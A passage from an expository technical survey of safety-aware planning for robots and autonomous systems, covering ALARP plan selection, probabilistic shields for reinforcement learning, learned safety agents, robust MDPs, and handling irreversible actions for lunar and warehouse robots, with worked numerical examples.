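The acceptable risk of falling in the last two tests was one in a hundred million. Without a risk model, the planner took the shortest route, at about a hundred times that risk, because it had at most a 10% chance of simulating one slip. The planner would need about three million simulated moves for a 95% chance of simulating one, and many more to estimate the risk accurately. With the risk model, the robot made two extra moves. The example is tiny, and a person can easily see which squares are dangerous, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not that engineers could write equally good risk models for a real site.

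### Choosing a plan with ALARP

The search returns several acceptable plans, and the planner needs a rule for choosing one. Eastwood and colleagues propose a rule based on ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety practice. Under ALARP, an operator keeps reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They mention £5 million per life saved as an example of a possible threshold.

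The rule sorts the plans from safest to most dangerous and starts with the safest. It moves to the next plan only if the safer one costs grossly more than its extra safety is worth, and otherwise stops. (The paper's pseudo-code leaves the test for disproportion open, so this is the reading that fits the principle.)

Suppose the rover in the earlier table is worth 800 units, and its owners call interference grossly disproportionate when it exceeds 2.5 times the benefit. They will then accept up to 2,000 units of interference per expected loss avoided. Compared with the detour, stopping adds 30 units of interference and avoids 0.001 of a loss, which is 30,000 units per loss, so the planner rejects stopping. Compared with slowing down, the detour adds 2,500 units per loss avoided, so the planner rejects the detour too. Compared with continuing, slowing down adds only 1,000 units per loss avoided,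 which is within the limit, so the rover slows down. A planner using a plain weighted sum, with the rover valued at 800, would have continued.

Comparing only neighbouring plans can lead to a poor choice. The partial detour, with an interference of 25 and a loss probability of 0.008, falls between the full detour and slowing down in the order of risk. The full detour adds just 833 units of interference per loss avoided compared with the partial one, so the planner selects it without comparing it with slowing down. Adding the partial detour, which the rover will not use, therefore triples the interference from 10 to 30. A designer can prevent this by comparing each plan with all the more dangerous ones. Eastwood and colleagues report no results for the ALARP rule, so its behaviour on larger sets of plans is untested.

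### Pilot or automation

An intervention can also change who deals with a hazard. *ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes a NASA project on cockpit alerts that identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards. Several subsystems can report the same hazard. For example, the vertical navigation system and the traffic display can both issue alerts that indicate a wrong altitude.

A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain causes produce observable effects, infers the probable hazards from the alerts. ALARMS then applies a threshold and gives the planner one level per hazard: nominal, advisory, caution, warning or directive. A directive, the most urgent level, calls for a response within 10 seconds, and a caution allows up to 40. The threshold discards information because a barely credible warning and a near-certain one can reach the planner as the same state.

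The planner uses a time-dependent MDP, in which actions take uncertain amounts of time and rewards depend on when they finish. It can leave each hazard to the pilot, hand it to the automation or ignore it for now. In the model, both the pilot and the automation eventually succeed. The reward is higher when the pilot resolves the hazard, but the automation is usually faster, and neither earns a reward after the deadline.

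Some invented numbers show how this affects the decision. Handling bad weather is worth 10 if the pilot does it and 5 if the automation does. Correcting the altitude is worth 6 if the pilot does it and 3 if the automation does. With plenty of time, the pilot can do both, for a total value of 16. Near the deadline, suppose the pilot working alone has a 50% chance of finishing both in time, while sharing the work with the automation raises the chance to 90%.

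| Assignment near the deadline | Altitude worth 6 | Altitude worth 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot handles both | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Pilot handles weather, automation handles altitude | 11.7 | 15.3 |
| Pilot handles altitude, automation handles weather | 9.9 | 17.1 |

Raising the value of the altitude correction reverses the assignment. Carlin and colleagues found the same pattern in their demonstration, which had a caution for weather, an advisory for altitude and a 20-second deadline. Early on, the planner assigned both hazards to the pilot. Close to the deadline, it assigned altitude to the automation. When they increased the reward for altitude with a slider, it assigned weather to the automation instead. Switching the flight phase from cruising to landing, when the pilot is modeled as busier, made the planner use the automation earlier.

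The model omits the possibility that the automation handles a hazard badly. The lower reward for automation could represent an average loss of quality, but moving the slider changes both the importance of the hazard and the penalty for automating it. The reversal in the demonstration follows from those assumptions and is not evidence about how pilots perform.

### An excavator with adjustable caution

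LUCIE, a robotic excavator at Lancaster University, had to cross a building site without toppling into a trench. Seward, Pace and Agate (2006), in *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments*, used a POMDP because the excavator could not be certain of the ground ahead. For each action, the planner predicts the probabilities of conditions such as tilt and speed. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of conditions that cause an accident, converts these into the probability of each hazard. The safety value of an action is

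V_safe(a) = Σᵢ Pr(hᵢ) Sev(hᵢ)

where Sev is a negative number that reflects the severity of hazard hᵢ. The planner chooses the action with the highest total value:

V_total(a) = W V_safe(a) + (1 − W) V_task(a)

V_task measures how far the action moves the excavator towards its target. A low W produces what Seward and colleagues call "task achieving" behaviour, and a high W produces "safety conscious" behaviour.

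This weighted sum weights safety W / (1 − W) times as heavily as the task. That ratio is 1 at W = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9, so equal changes in W do not have equal effects. The effect of W also depends on the scoring scales. If an engineer doubled every severity score, W = 0.5 would treat safety as W = 0.67 did before.

In simulation, the excavator at W = 0.1 failed to avoid the trench and toppled. At W = 0.75 it steered away earlier than at W = 0.5, and earlier still when the trench's position was less certain. The next table gives the results when the excavator had only a rough estimate of the ground's slope, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees.

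| W | Decisions to stop and observe | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 26 |

Most of the interference at high settings came from looking at the ground, not from longer routes. The excavator made 28 more decisions in the last row than in the first, and 23 of them were observations. At 2.5 seconds per decision, the trip grew from about 52 seconds to 122. An MDP planner would assign no value to these pauses because it assumes the state is already known.

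Higher settings also lowered the average and maximum risk, but these were the excavator's estimates. Seward and colleagues report no accident rate over repeated runs, so the tests show that the setting changes behaviour in the expected direction, but not how safe any particular value is. The planner looked only two steps ahead and could steer towards the trench before turning away. Looking further ahead makes the calculation much slower. With five actions and four possible observations at each step, two steps give 400 sequences and five steps give 3.2 million.

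### Lunar rovers

Joint planning of this kind is now relevant to rovers near the Moon's south pole, where a solar-powered vehicle can run out of energy in the shadows. NASA's Ames Research Center developed SHERPA, the System Health Enabled Realtime Planning Advisor, to help people plan routes for VIPER, a rover built to search for ice. NASA cancelled VIPER in July 2024, then hired Blue Origin in September 2025 to prepare to deliver the rover in late 2027, with an option for the flight. SHERPA has therefore not yet supported a rover on the Moon.

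*Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions by a Solar-Powered Rover* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) treats the journey out of the shadows as a separate problem. Random faults delay the rover, and the planner computes the policy that maximises its probability of reaching a safe place with enough energy left. The objective gives no weight to science, which is appropriate when the rover is already in trouble.

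The same probabilities can help a mission planner decide when to leave. Suppose sunlight is a six-hour drive away, faults occur on average once every ten hours of driving, and each fault delays the rover by three hours. A rover that leaves with 10 hours of energy can survive one fault and has about an 88% chance of reaching sunlight. Leaving three hours earlier, with 13 hours of energy, interferes with the task by taking away three hours of science, but the rover can then survive two faults and its chance rises to about 98%.

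### How the model grows

Using the original version of the model, Gleirscher and colleagues added entries from their list one at a time to measure how quickly a joint model grows. The times are for optimising the controller's own scores.

| Hazards and accidents | Combinations of phases kept | MDP states | PRISM time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 322 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5 | 930 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,088 | 1.5 |
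| 4 | 16 | 7,675 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 36 | 21,281 | 46.6 |
| 6 | 50 | 21,965 | 53.8 |
| 7 | 122 | 21,670 | 51.1 |

Adding the fourth entry, the workbench hazard, made the model seven times as large. The last two entries are accidents for which the controller has no precautions of its own. They add constraints but no new choices, so the levelling off in model size at the end of the table is less encouraging than it looks.

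Seven entries with three phases each could form 2,187 combinations, but constraints in the risk structure reduce these to 122. One constraint is that the workbench and welder hazards exclude each other, which left the second operator unprotected. Accounting for that operator would mean dropping this rule and tracking another position. With four possible locations, the position alone could make the model up to four times as large.

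The number of states in ALARMS would grow faster. Two hazards with five alert levels each have 25 joint states, and solving the demonstration took 40.5 seconds, too long for an alert that needs a response within 10 seconds. All 20 hazards would have 5²⁰ joint states, or about 95 trillion. Carlin and colleagues planned to compute policies for combinations of hazards in advance and look them up in a table in flight. If no more than two hazards are above nominal at once, there are only 3,121 states, and solving all 190 pairs at the demonstration's speed would take just over two hours for each flight phase. Allowing three at once raises the number of states to 76,081. That table would have no entry for an aircraft with a fourth hazard above nominal, so the designer would still need a rule for that case.

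## Overriding a task policy only where needed

A joint model has to describe the task as well as the hazards, so it soon becomes large. A *shield* avoids this by leaving the task policy outside the model. The task policy proposes an action, and the shield replaces it only if the action's danger exceeds a threshold. Some shields act earlier and give the task policy a list of allowed actions. Both kinds of shield need a model of the hazards but not of the task's rewards, and they work with any task policy, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

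In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested this on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full model of one maze must record which dots remain, and has about 10⁵⁰ states. Safety depends only on where the player and the ghosts are, so a model used only for safety can omit the dots, which reduces it to about 10¹² states. That is still too many to solve at once, so they computed the shield in pieces and looked only ten steps ahead.

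### Safety values and thresholds

For each action in each state, the shield needs the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define this risk over the next h steps as

risk(s, a, h) = Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) risk(s′, h − 1)

where risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The calculation is a Bellman backup that minimises danger instead of maximising reward.

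An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is at or below a fixed limit. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available. The shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a if

δ × risk of a ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield allows everything, and at 1 it allows only the safest action.

Suppose the rover at the edge of the sand can continue, slow down or detour. The rover table gives the loss probability for each action. The task policy picks the allowed action with the highest task value.

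| δ | Allowed actions | Action taken | Interference | Probability of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Continue, slow down, detour | Continue | 0 | 0.020 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.2 | Slow down, detour | Slow down | 10 | 0.010 |
| Above 0.2 | Detour | Detour | 30 | 0.002 |

Raising δ makes the rover safer and leaves the task policy with fewer options. Which actions the shield allows also depends on what other actions are available. If the rover can also stop, the lowest risk falls from 0.002 to 0.001, and a shield with δ = 0.15 no longer allows slowing down. The rover then takes the detour, so adding an action it doesn't use has changed its choice, as happened under the ALARP rule. In the dust storm that adds 0.03 to every probability, the ratios between the risks shrink, and even δ = 0.5 lets the rover continue. If one action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has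 any risk, even one in a billion.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) applies the relative threshold to the probability of staying safe. An action's probability must be at least λ times the best achievable one. With λ = 0.99 and the same three actions, the rover needs a 0.988 chance of survival, so it may slow down but not continue. In the storm it needs 0.958, and the same two actions remain allowed. This version behaves much like slack, but λ has to be very close to 1 when the harm is severe, because at λ = 0.9 the shield would allow a 10% chance of losing the rover.

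Absolute thresholds are stricter than relative ones in dangerous places. In an example from Cano Córdoba, the best action has a 0.75 chance of staying safe and the threshold is 0.6. An absolute threshold requires 0.6, while a relative one accepts 0.45. But an absolute threshold may leave no allowed action. Rieder and colleagues call such states dangerous, and call a state critical if some of its actions meet the limit and others do not. In a dangerous state, their shield allows only the least risky action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same fallback for absolute thresholds. Rieder and colleagues also mention a fixed response such as halting, but halting would be a poor choice for the rover when it is racing a storm to shelter, because stopping is then its most dangerous action.

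They tested their shield on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, where each move has a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction. In one position the shield blocked a move north because, even if the agent then moved as safely as possible, the routes from there into a hole had a combined probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075. The shield can show these routes to an operator who wants to know why it blocked the move.

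### Limits on a step and limits on a whole run

A threshold on each step lets small risks accumulate, as they did over two hundred crossings of the sand. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two optional risks of 0.1 followed by an unavoidable risk of 0.1. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 0.19, and taking both brings it to 0.271. If the limit for the run is 0.2, the agent may take either optional risk but not both. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because in each state the risky action is less than twice as dangerous as the safe one. To enforce the limit, the shield has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

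Even a shield with perfect memory cannot always enforce a risk limit without interfering with acceptable policies. Suppose the rover is equally likely to be sent to either of two sites. Each site has a safe action and an action that is certain to destroy the rover, and the limit on the probability of loss is 0.5. A policy meets the limit if it takes the fatal action at no more than one site. When the rover reaches a site, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done at the other. If it allows the fatal action at both sites, some policies will break the limit. If it blocks the action at one of them, it interferes with a policy that takes the fatal action only there and so meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can enforce the limit and also leave every acceptable policy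 alone.

The *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and intervenes once the total exceeds the budget. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it cannot guarantee that risk stays within the limit. The *pessimistic* shield can, because it assumes the worst about those paths. In the experiments, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, while the pessimistic shield was as strict as one that tolerates no avoidable risk.

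A third design starts strict and adds choices from a log of past behaviour, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The shield stays safe throughout, but it may need a long log. A trivial choice added early can also use up allowable risk that a more useful choice needs later. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and restricts actions in the enlarged MDP. This guarantees safety during and after training and preserves the best achievable reward, provided the designer knows the probabilities that govern safety.

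### Results with learning agents

Jansen and colleagues compared an agent learning to play PAC-MAN with and without a shield over 300 training games.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield still raised the average score from −129 to 340, although computing it took about five and a half hours. These results are little help in judging how much caution interferes with a task, because a caught player loses 500 points and the game ends, so avoiding harm is most of the task. A rover that takes a detour to avoid a hazard does less science.

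The second test, a forklift in a warehouse, shows that a shield can be useful without covering every state. The forklift completed 16% of its runs with no shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more places than that had little further effect.

If the task stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ until it resumes and then restore the old value. A rover restricted to the detour by δ = 0.5 could slow down instead once δ reached 0.2. This prevents a permanent standstill, but it allows more danger whenever the task is stuck, whether or not the delay matters.

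### Uncertain and delayed observations

In a POMDP, the risk of an action depends on the planner's belief about the state. Suppose a warehouse robot is 90% sure that an aisle is clear, and that driving fast has a 2% chance of a collision in a clear aisle and a 40% chance in a cluttered one. The risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the action. If another observation makes the robot 95% sure, the risk falls to 0.039 and the shield allows it.

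*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) presents such a shield for a planner that uses tree search. An expert writes a rule with a number missing, such as "drive fast if the probability of clutter is below x". A solver then finds the value of x, for example 7%, that makes the rule agree with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible. The expert can add a strict requirement, such as a collision risk of at most 5%. While the robot operates, the shield removes actions that break the rule, and the tree search chooses among the rest.

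Researchers tested the shielding method on two standard benchmarks and on the speed and battery management of mobile robots. To create risky decisions, they gave the planner a badly tuned search setting or too few simulations, and report that shielding can raise its total reward. The solver fits the rule to records of the planner's own behaviour, so it can tolerate occasional mistakes in them. But a mistake the planner makes most of the time would become part of the rule, unless the expert's requirement excluded it.

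Observations can also arrive late. If a pedestrian walks at up to 2 metres per second and the car's data are half a second old, the pedestrian may be anywhere within a metre of the last known position. The delay-resilient shields of Cano Córdoba allow an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. They do not account for how likely each state is, so they interfere more as the delay grows.

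When such a shield replaces an action, it often has several safe alternatives. Cano Córdoba compares two ways of choosing among them. One prefers states that would remain safe under the longest observation delay, and the other prefers states the most steps from harm. In a grid world, both tended to steady the system, so the shield intervened less often.

### Learning when to intervene

The shields above start from a model of the hazards or a simulator. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, a revision of a paper from 2021, instead train a *safety agent* by trial and error. It plays a *Markov game*, an MDP with more than one decision-maker, against a *task agent* that maximises the task reward. At each step, the task agent proposes an action. The safety agent first decides whether to intervene at all, and if it does, its own action replaces the proposal. It maximises

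E[ Σₜ γᵗ (−Lₜ − c × Iₜ) ]

where Lₜ is the safety cost at step t, c is a fixed cost per intervention, and Iₜ is 1 if the safety agent intervenes at that step and 0 otherwise. It therefore intervenes only when this lowers the expected total of present and future safety costs by more than c. Without that cost, it could take control everywhere at no loss to itself.

The fixed cost c makes interventions rarer but does not measure how much each one interferes with the task. Suppose losing the rover costs 1,000 units and c is 15. For the safety agent, continuing has an expected cost of 20, slowing down 10 + 15 = 25, the detour 2 + 15 = 17, and stopping 1 + 15 = 16. The agent therefore stops the rover, giving up 60 units of task value to avoid 19 units of expected harm. If c instead equaled the task value each action gives up, the totals would be 20 for continuing, 20 for slowing down, 32 for the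 detour and 61 for stopping, making stopping the worst choice.

Mguni and colleagues prove that, for a given task policy, repeated backups converge to the safety agent's best value function. They also prove convergence for a version of Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience, and for one that approximates those values with a linear function. Learning the value functions and the intervention rule together was unstable in practice, so for their experiments they trained a separate intervention policy with a standard algorithm that these theorems do not cover. Convergence also would not guarantee safety, because the safety agent minimises harm but does not have to keep it below any limit.

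In the first benchmark, the shortest route to a goal crossed a zone where each step had a 50% chance of a cost of 100. DESTA learned the shortest safe route faster than the six methods it was compared with. It also had the lowest safety costs in a simulated Moon landing, where leaving a band around the landing site counted as a violation, and in a version of Frozen Lake. A policy trained only for reward solved the route problem safely and quickly after the researchers attached a safety agent to it. These are small simulated tasks, and the landing results come from five training runs per method, so the findings are weak evidence about physical robots.

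A safety agent that learns without a model has to experience violations before it can prevent them. That is acceptable in a game, but a rover team would have to train the agent in a simulator, which is itself a model. More recent shields use a model but learn it from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a learned model that gives a range for each transition probability, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses such ranges. If the data put the chance of bogging down between 0.004 and 0.02, a shield with a limit of 0.01 assumes the worst value, 0.02, and blocks the crossing. Once more data narrow the range to between 0.005 and 0.008, the shield allows the crossing. If no action meets the limit, both methods allow the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest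 one.

### Severity and the cost of overriding

Most of these shields divide states into safe and unsafe, so they treat every violation alike. If a shield counts both a scratched solar panel and a lost rover as unsafe and limits the probability of a violation to 0.005, it would allow an action with a 0.004 chance of losing the rover but block one with a 0.01 chance of a scratch. The designer can set a separate limit for each harm, such as 0.05 for scratches and 0.002 for loss. This works even when severity categories are only ranked. But every added limit removes options, and an action that meets one limit may exceed another.

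DESTA can represent severity directly by giving worse violations a higher safety cost. It adds these costs together, so many scratches can outweigh a small chance of losing the rover. A designer who wants to set a firm limit on severe harm but only penalize minor damage could use a shield for severe harm and a learned safety agent for minor damage.

Some overrides also matter more than others. Cano Córdoba pointed out that the usual definition of minimal interference gives every override the same weight, and developed *fairness shields*, which assign each override a cost. These shields check a series of decisions about people from different groups, such as decisions on loan applications. A shield must satisfy a fairness condition by the end of a fixed period at the lowest expected cost, so it can reverse a borderline rejection rather than a clear one. For the rover, the condition would be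 a limit on the probability of loss and the cost would be interference, which makes the problem a constrained MDP.

### When the smallest override costs more

The override that disturbs the task least now can lead to a larger one later. Suppose the rover reaches a valley where the sand gets softer further in. At the entrance, slowing down and turning round both meet the shield's limit. Slowing down has an interference of 2 and turning round 10, so a shield that minimises interference at each step slows the rover down. With probability 0.6, the ground ahead then becomes so soft that the shield allows only backing out, which has an interference of 30. The expected total is 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 20, twice the interference of turning round at once. Slowing down is better only if the chance of having to back out is below about 27%.

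A horizon that is too short causes similar safety problems. In the PAC-MAN mazes with three or four ghosts, a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not stop the ghosts from surrounding the player before it could win.

A shield can plan over its future overrides by solving

W(s) = minₐ [ I(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

where a ranges over the allowed actions, I(s, a) is the interference of an action, and W(s) is the lowest expected total interference from state s. In the valley, this makes the rover turn round at the entrance. But calculating interference requires task values, so the shield now needs the part of the model that it was designed to leave out.

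If the task policy can still learn, the designer can train it with the shield in place. Entering the valley then often leads to a retreat that reduces the policy's reward, so the policy learns to turn round without an override, whereas a fixed policy would keep driving in.

DESTA's safety agent also plans ahead, because each intervention, now or later, adds a penalty of c. In the valley, turning the rover round gives a total penalty of c, while slowing down and perhaps backing out gives 1.6c on average, ignoring discounting. In Frozen Lake, the safety agent learned to intervene on the first move, sending the agent right instead of down towards the dangerous squares. However, its penalty depends on the number of interventions rather than the task value lost, so it would still turn the rover round if that reduced task value by 50 units instead of 10.

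## Where the trade-off breaks down

A planner can weigh severity against interference correctly and still choose a dangerous action, because its probabilities are estimates, its sensor readings are sometimes wrong and its precautions may fail. It can also be so cautious that it never finishes the task.

### Wrong probabilities

Suppose the probabilities in the rover table are correct and the penalty for losing the rover is 5,000 units. The detour is then the best action, with a total of 40. But the planner uses its own estimates of those probabilities. The next table shows which action it selects by weighted sum when some estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. The true total is the interference plus 5,000 times the true probability of loss.

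| Planner's estimates | Action chosen | True total | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Detour | 40 | 0 |
| All ten times too low | Continue | 100 | 60 |
| Only "continue" ten times too low | Continue | 100 | 60 |
| All ten times too high | Stop | 65 | 25 |
| Only "detour" ten times too high | Slow down | 60 | 20 |

Underestimates do the most harm here because they send the rover across the sand at full speed. Overestimating every risk wastes task time on a needless stop. Overestimating only the detour's risk makes the rover slow down instead of taking the detour, which reduces interference by 20 units but raises the probability of loss from 0.002 to 0.010. A limit of 0.005 on the probability of loss does not help if every estimate is ten times too low. Continuing then appears to carry a risk of 0.002, so the planner allows it even though the true risk is four times the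 limit. Strict priority is less sensitive to this error because multiplying every probability by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the rover still stops.

Observing losses is a slow way to correct such estimates. If the true probability of loss is 0.020 per crossing, a rover team would need about 150 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing one, and that loss would end the mission. Engineers can learn faster by checking the model's predictions of more common events that precede a loss, such as wheel slip.

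A *robust MDP* is a partial answer. Like the shields that use ranges of transition probabilities, it assumes the worst case for each action, and the planner picks the action whose worst case is best:

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here p ranges over the transition probabilities that the designer considers possible for action a in state s. In the earlier backup at the edge of the sand, a 10% chance of bogging down gave driving a Q-value of 39.4, against 33 for the detour. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the worst-case value of driving is −2 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10) = 32.2, so the planner takes the detour. It would drive if the highest possible chance were below about 28%.

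If the original 10% was right, the detour wastes 6.4 units. The standard robust calculation can waste more, because it uses the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. Suppose wind has blown loose dust into one of two valleys, and nobody knows which. A robust planner treats both valleys as dusty, so it may reject a route that crosses both, even though only one crossing is bad. The range of probabilities can also be wrong. If the designer sets the chance of bogging down at 5% to 15% when it is really 30%, the planner chooses the route through the sand.

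### Hazards missing from the model

A range of probabilities covers only outcomes in the model. If a planner has no state for a wheel cut by a rock, it gives that outcome a probability of zero, however wide its other ranges are.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) looks for such gaps in a design for warehouse robots that work among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who heads a robotics safety group at Amazon Robotics, uses system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding commands that would be unsafe in a particular context even if no part has failed. The results are scenarios that engineers worked out on paper, not accidents.

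In one scenario, the warehouse lighting changes colour and the robot's vision accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without raising an alarm. The error rate rises from 1.8% to 8.3%, so a planner still using the original figure would underestimate errors by a factor of nearly five. In another scenario, workers wear yellow vests and no longer look like the people in the training data.

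Negri proposes a supervisor that checks the robot's inputs for unfamiliar conditions and its performance for gradual decline. If it finds either, it reduces the robot's speed to at most 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. The supervisor does not need to identify the hazard, but a hazard that looks ordinary would not trigger it. The design was still under development in March 2026, and a planned pilot with ten robots had no date.

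Another approach is to let the planner investigate the fault. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that uses a language model as its planner to repair equipment and deliver cargo at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In six of the sixteen missions, the cause of the fault was missing from the rover's formal model. For example, one power unit tripped again 30 seconds after each reset because its radiator shutter was closed and it overheated. The rover completed all 18 runs of these missions because the language model found remedies that nobody had listed.

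Two sets of pre-written procedures completed none of the six missions, stopping instead to request new instructions from Earth. Engineers then revised both sets for six missions with unexpected conditions that the engineers had by then diagnosed. One revised set completed four of these missions, and the other completed all six.

The missing causes in this study delayed repairs but did not make any action dangerous. The rover checks only listed conditions before it acts, so it would have missed an unlisted condition that made an action harmful.

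### Wrong observations and irreversible actions

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the rover's information is wrong or incomplete. The base's inventory might list a part in the wrong place, or a stand might already hold something. Most such mistakes only delay the rover, because it can reach for a part, find nothing and look elsewhere. But two actions are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit ruins the connector, and cargo locks in place once the rover hands it over.

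Every action has preconditions, such as an empty stand, and the rover records each one as true, false or undecided. The study compared three rules for acting on this record. Two are named after older planning methods, and the third, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), is new. The last two columns cover 27 runs for each rule.

| Rule | Reversible actions need | Irreversible actions need | Successful runs | Median time (seconds) |
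|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false | 24 | 801 |
| AKR | No precondition known to be false | Every precondition verified | 25 | 991 |
| K-replanner | Every precondition verified | Every precondition verified | 25 | 1,098 |

When AKR cannot tell whether a precondition of an irreversible action holds, it requests the set of measurements that would settle the question using the fewest resources. If no set can finish in time, for instance because Earth is about to drop below the rover's horizon and cannot send approval, the rover does not take the action.

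Across all runs of the full simulation, the rover under the FF-Replan rule reached 21 decision points, where the plan called for an irreversible action with an undecided precondition. It acted every time, and eight of the actions were hazardous: six handovers onto an occupied stand and two removals from a live unit. Under AKR, the rover reached 23 decision points, withheld the action at all of them, and took no hazardous action. However, six of the eight hazardous actions happened in runs where the researchers had inserted a premature action into the plan, so 8 in 21 is a poor estimate of how often the planner would go wrong on its own.

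In 17 of 19 cases, the rover only had to read a label once to check, which took 5.7 seconds. Even if only 1 in 100 unchecked actions were hazardous, that reading would be worthwhile whenever a mistake wasted more than 570 seconds of mission time. Getting into position to check could take much longer. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the label, so it had to put the cargo back, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes.

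The researchers ran many more trials in a simpler simulation, with a search program as the planner. When all observations were correct, the rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with AKR, but took one in about 7% of trials with the FF-Replan rule. In a repair that needed approval from Earth, the rover using the FF-Replan rule removed the module before the reply arrived in 27,999 of 28,000 trials, so asking for help did not improve safety. Earth would have refused in about half of those trials.

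Wrong observations can make AKR fail too, since a false reading may seem to verify a precondition that does not hold. AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%, but it took 2 in 1,000 trials at 5% and 4 in 1,000 at 10%. In the full simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong, which is within the range where AKR took no hazardous actions. But zero in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which is not negligible compared with the probabilities in the rover table.

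The guarantee behind AKR assumes that actions change only what the model lists, that conclusive measurements are correct, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. The trials drew sensor errors independently, but a deep shadow could spoil several readings at once. The clock also stopped during the language model's computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR. On a real rover, that delay could use up the time available for a check.

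The designer must also know which actions are irreversible. The study classed picking up and placing objects as reversible, but the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts and could not lift them off the ground. Five AKR runs ended for this reason. Spirit's drivers would have had the same problem, because driving forward is normally reversible and became irreversible only when the crust broke. A planner can treat any action with a plausible irreversible outcome as irreversible, but it would then need to check the ground before nearly every drive.

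### Interacting hazards

Checking each part of a system separately does not show that the parts are safe together. In another scenario Negri analyses, the warehouse robot is among 15 people and 8 other robots. The design requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance, in at least 95% of cases. Every component meets its specification, but the crowded scene raises the total delay to 116 milliseconds.

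The slides list this as a violation of the constraint that the robot must stay out of restricted zones and always be able to move. But the unsafe command they link to the scenario is a late stop near a person, which seems more relevant to the braking-distance constraint.

Suppose a robot must respond within 100 milliseconds, and the limits for each stage are 35 milliseconds for the camera, 50 for recognition, 25 for planning and 20 for the brake signal. These limits add up to 130, so a robot can meet all four and still respond too late. For example, a robot that took 33, 45, 20 and 18 milliseconds would pass every test but need 116 in total.

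At 2 metres per second, the extra 16 milliseconds add only about 3 centimetres to the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake. The delay is more serious with 50 robots in a zone designed for 20, where it grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds and that distance grows from about 4 centimetres to 36.

Engineers can set the individual limits so that their sum doesn't exceed the overall limit, and the robot can measure the total delay while it works. If the planner includes that delay in its state, it can respond with a mild intervention. When the delay is 116 milliseconds, slowing from 2.0 to about 1.7 metres per second keeps the distance travelled before braking at 20 centimetres.

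One hazard can also hide another from the sensors. In a third scenario, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, or two scans, just as a person steps into the hidden area. Separately planned safety processes for traffic and for people might each detect no problem, because the first tracks a robot that is keeping its distance and the second detects no person.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

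Even with a correct model, the constraints may conflict. Suppose the rover's probability of loss must not exceed 0.005, and its interference must not exceed 20 because it has to reach a relay point on time. Continuing and slowing down are too dangerous, while the detour and the stop take too long. Choosing among them at random does not help either, since the lowest average interference at a risk of 0.005 is 22.5.

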